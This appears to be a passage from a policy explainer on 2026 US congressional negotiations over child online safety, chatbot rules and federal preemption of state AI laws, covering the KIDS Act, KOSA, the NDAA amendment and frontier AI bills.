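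Trahan's concern is legitimate because courts have blocked many state laws, but the House text may not avoid the problem. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression opposes it on First Amendment grounds too, and NetChoice preferred it to the Senate's version but predicted that it would fail the same constitutional test. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts have treated some limits on design features as not restricting speech, but have struck down other rules under strict scrutiny. A duty limited to features such as autoplay would probably be safer than one that depends on the subject of a video.

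The dispute is mostly about social media. Neither chamber's chatbot provisions depend on whether Instagram should owe teenagers a duty of care, but they are in the same packages as the social media provisions. Congress could pass a separate chatbot bill combining the House's crisis referrals with the Senate's parental controls. The sponsors may resist this, because popular chatbot measures make the rest of each package harder to vote against.

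### The June negotiation

While the House was finishing the KIDS Act, the White House was trying in the Senate to trade child-safety laws for preemption. Stan, citing Axios, reported on 10 June that Blackburn was leading the drafting. In return for the three-year block on state AI laws, Congress would pass KOSA, federal age verification and the NO FAKES Act, which would give people a property right in their own voice and likeness so they could act against deepfakes.

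Under the trade, Blackburn would get a bill she had promoted for years, and the administration would get the national standard that Congress had refused in 2025. But child-safety groups would have to give up state chatbot laws in exchange for a federal KOSA aimed mainly at social media. Parents worried about AI companions might have lost more than they gained, depending on what the age-verification part required.

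The terms may also have shifted during June. By the end of the month, Roll Call was describing preemption of state AI laws in some subject areas, which sounds narrower than a general three-year block. Blumenthal said he wanted to stop the White House "forming an alliance with Big Tech". The House may have been pursuing its own bargain. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *Unpacking the scope of the KIDS Act* that its leaders expected White House support for their bill, possibly in exchange for backing preemptive AI legislation later.

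The Senate deal appears never to have reached a vote, and senators handled its two halves separately over the summer. The Commerce Committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, cancelled a meeting on a wider AI bill so the committee could focus on child safety, which led to the August votes. By September, Cruz, the Senate majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating preemption, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would override state AI laws and create a duty of care for AI developers, but that duty would cover catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, and not harm to children. The negotiators hadn't published a text.

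### The position in December 2026

In the last weeks of the session, child-safety advocates put much of their hope in the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A proposed amendment to the Senate's version contained a bill by Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin. Under the Hawley-Durbin bill, more victims of child sexual exploitation could sue a platform that had encouraged the abuse or made it easier, provided the platform had acted at least recklessly. Some platforms would also face penalties if they failed to report child sexual abuse material. Mollenkamp (2026), *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, describes the situation as of 17 November.

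The Hawley–Durbin bill would expand liability, but not in the open-ended way the White House warned about, because victims would have to prove at least recklessness. It could matter for an AI company that ignored repeated reports of people using its service to exploit children, but it would do little for a family whose son was harmed by a chatbot's own replies about suicide.

A related bill, the DEFIANCE Act, would let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves. It passed the Senate in January 2026, but the House had not taken it up by mid-November.

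Three newer proposals on advanced AI mostly address dangers other than those to children. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Those powers target the most capable models, but a companion app can harm a child without using one. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so the California and New York chatbot rules would stay in place.

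The federal protections already in force, COPPA and the Take It Down Act, predate the framework. The KIDS Act has passed only the House, and the Senate's KOSA and CHATBOT Act have cleared only a committee. Both chambers have approved extending COPPA to teenagers, but in different versions, so the extension isn't law either. The GUARD Act has not been enacted, and Blackburn's broader plan is still a draft.
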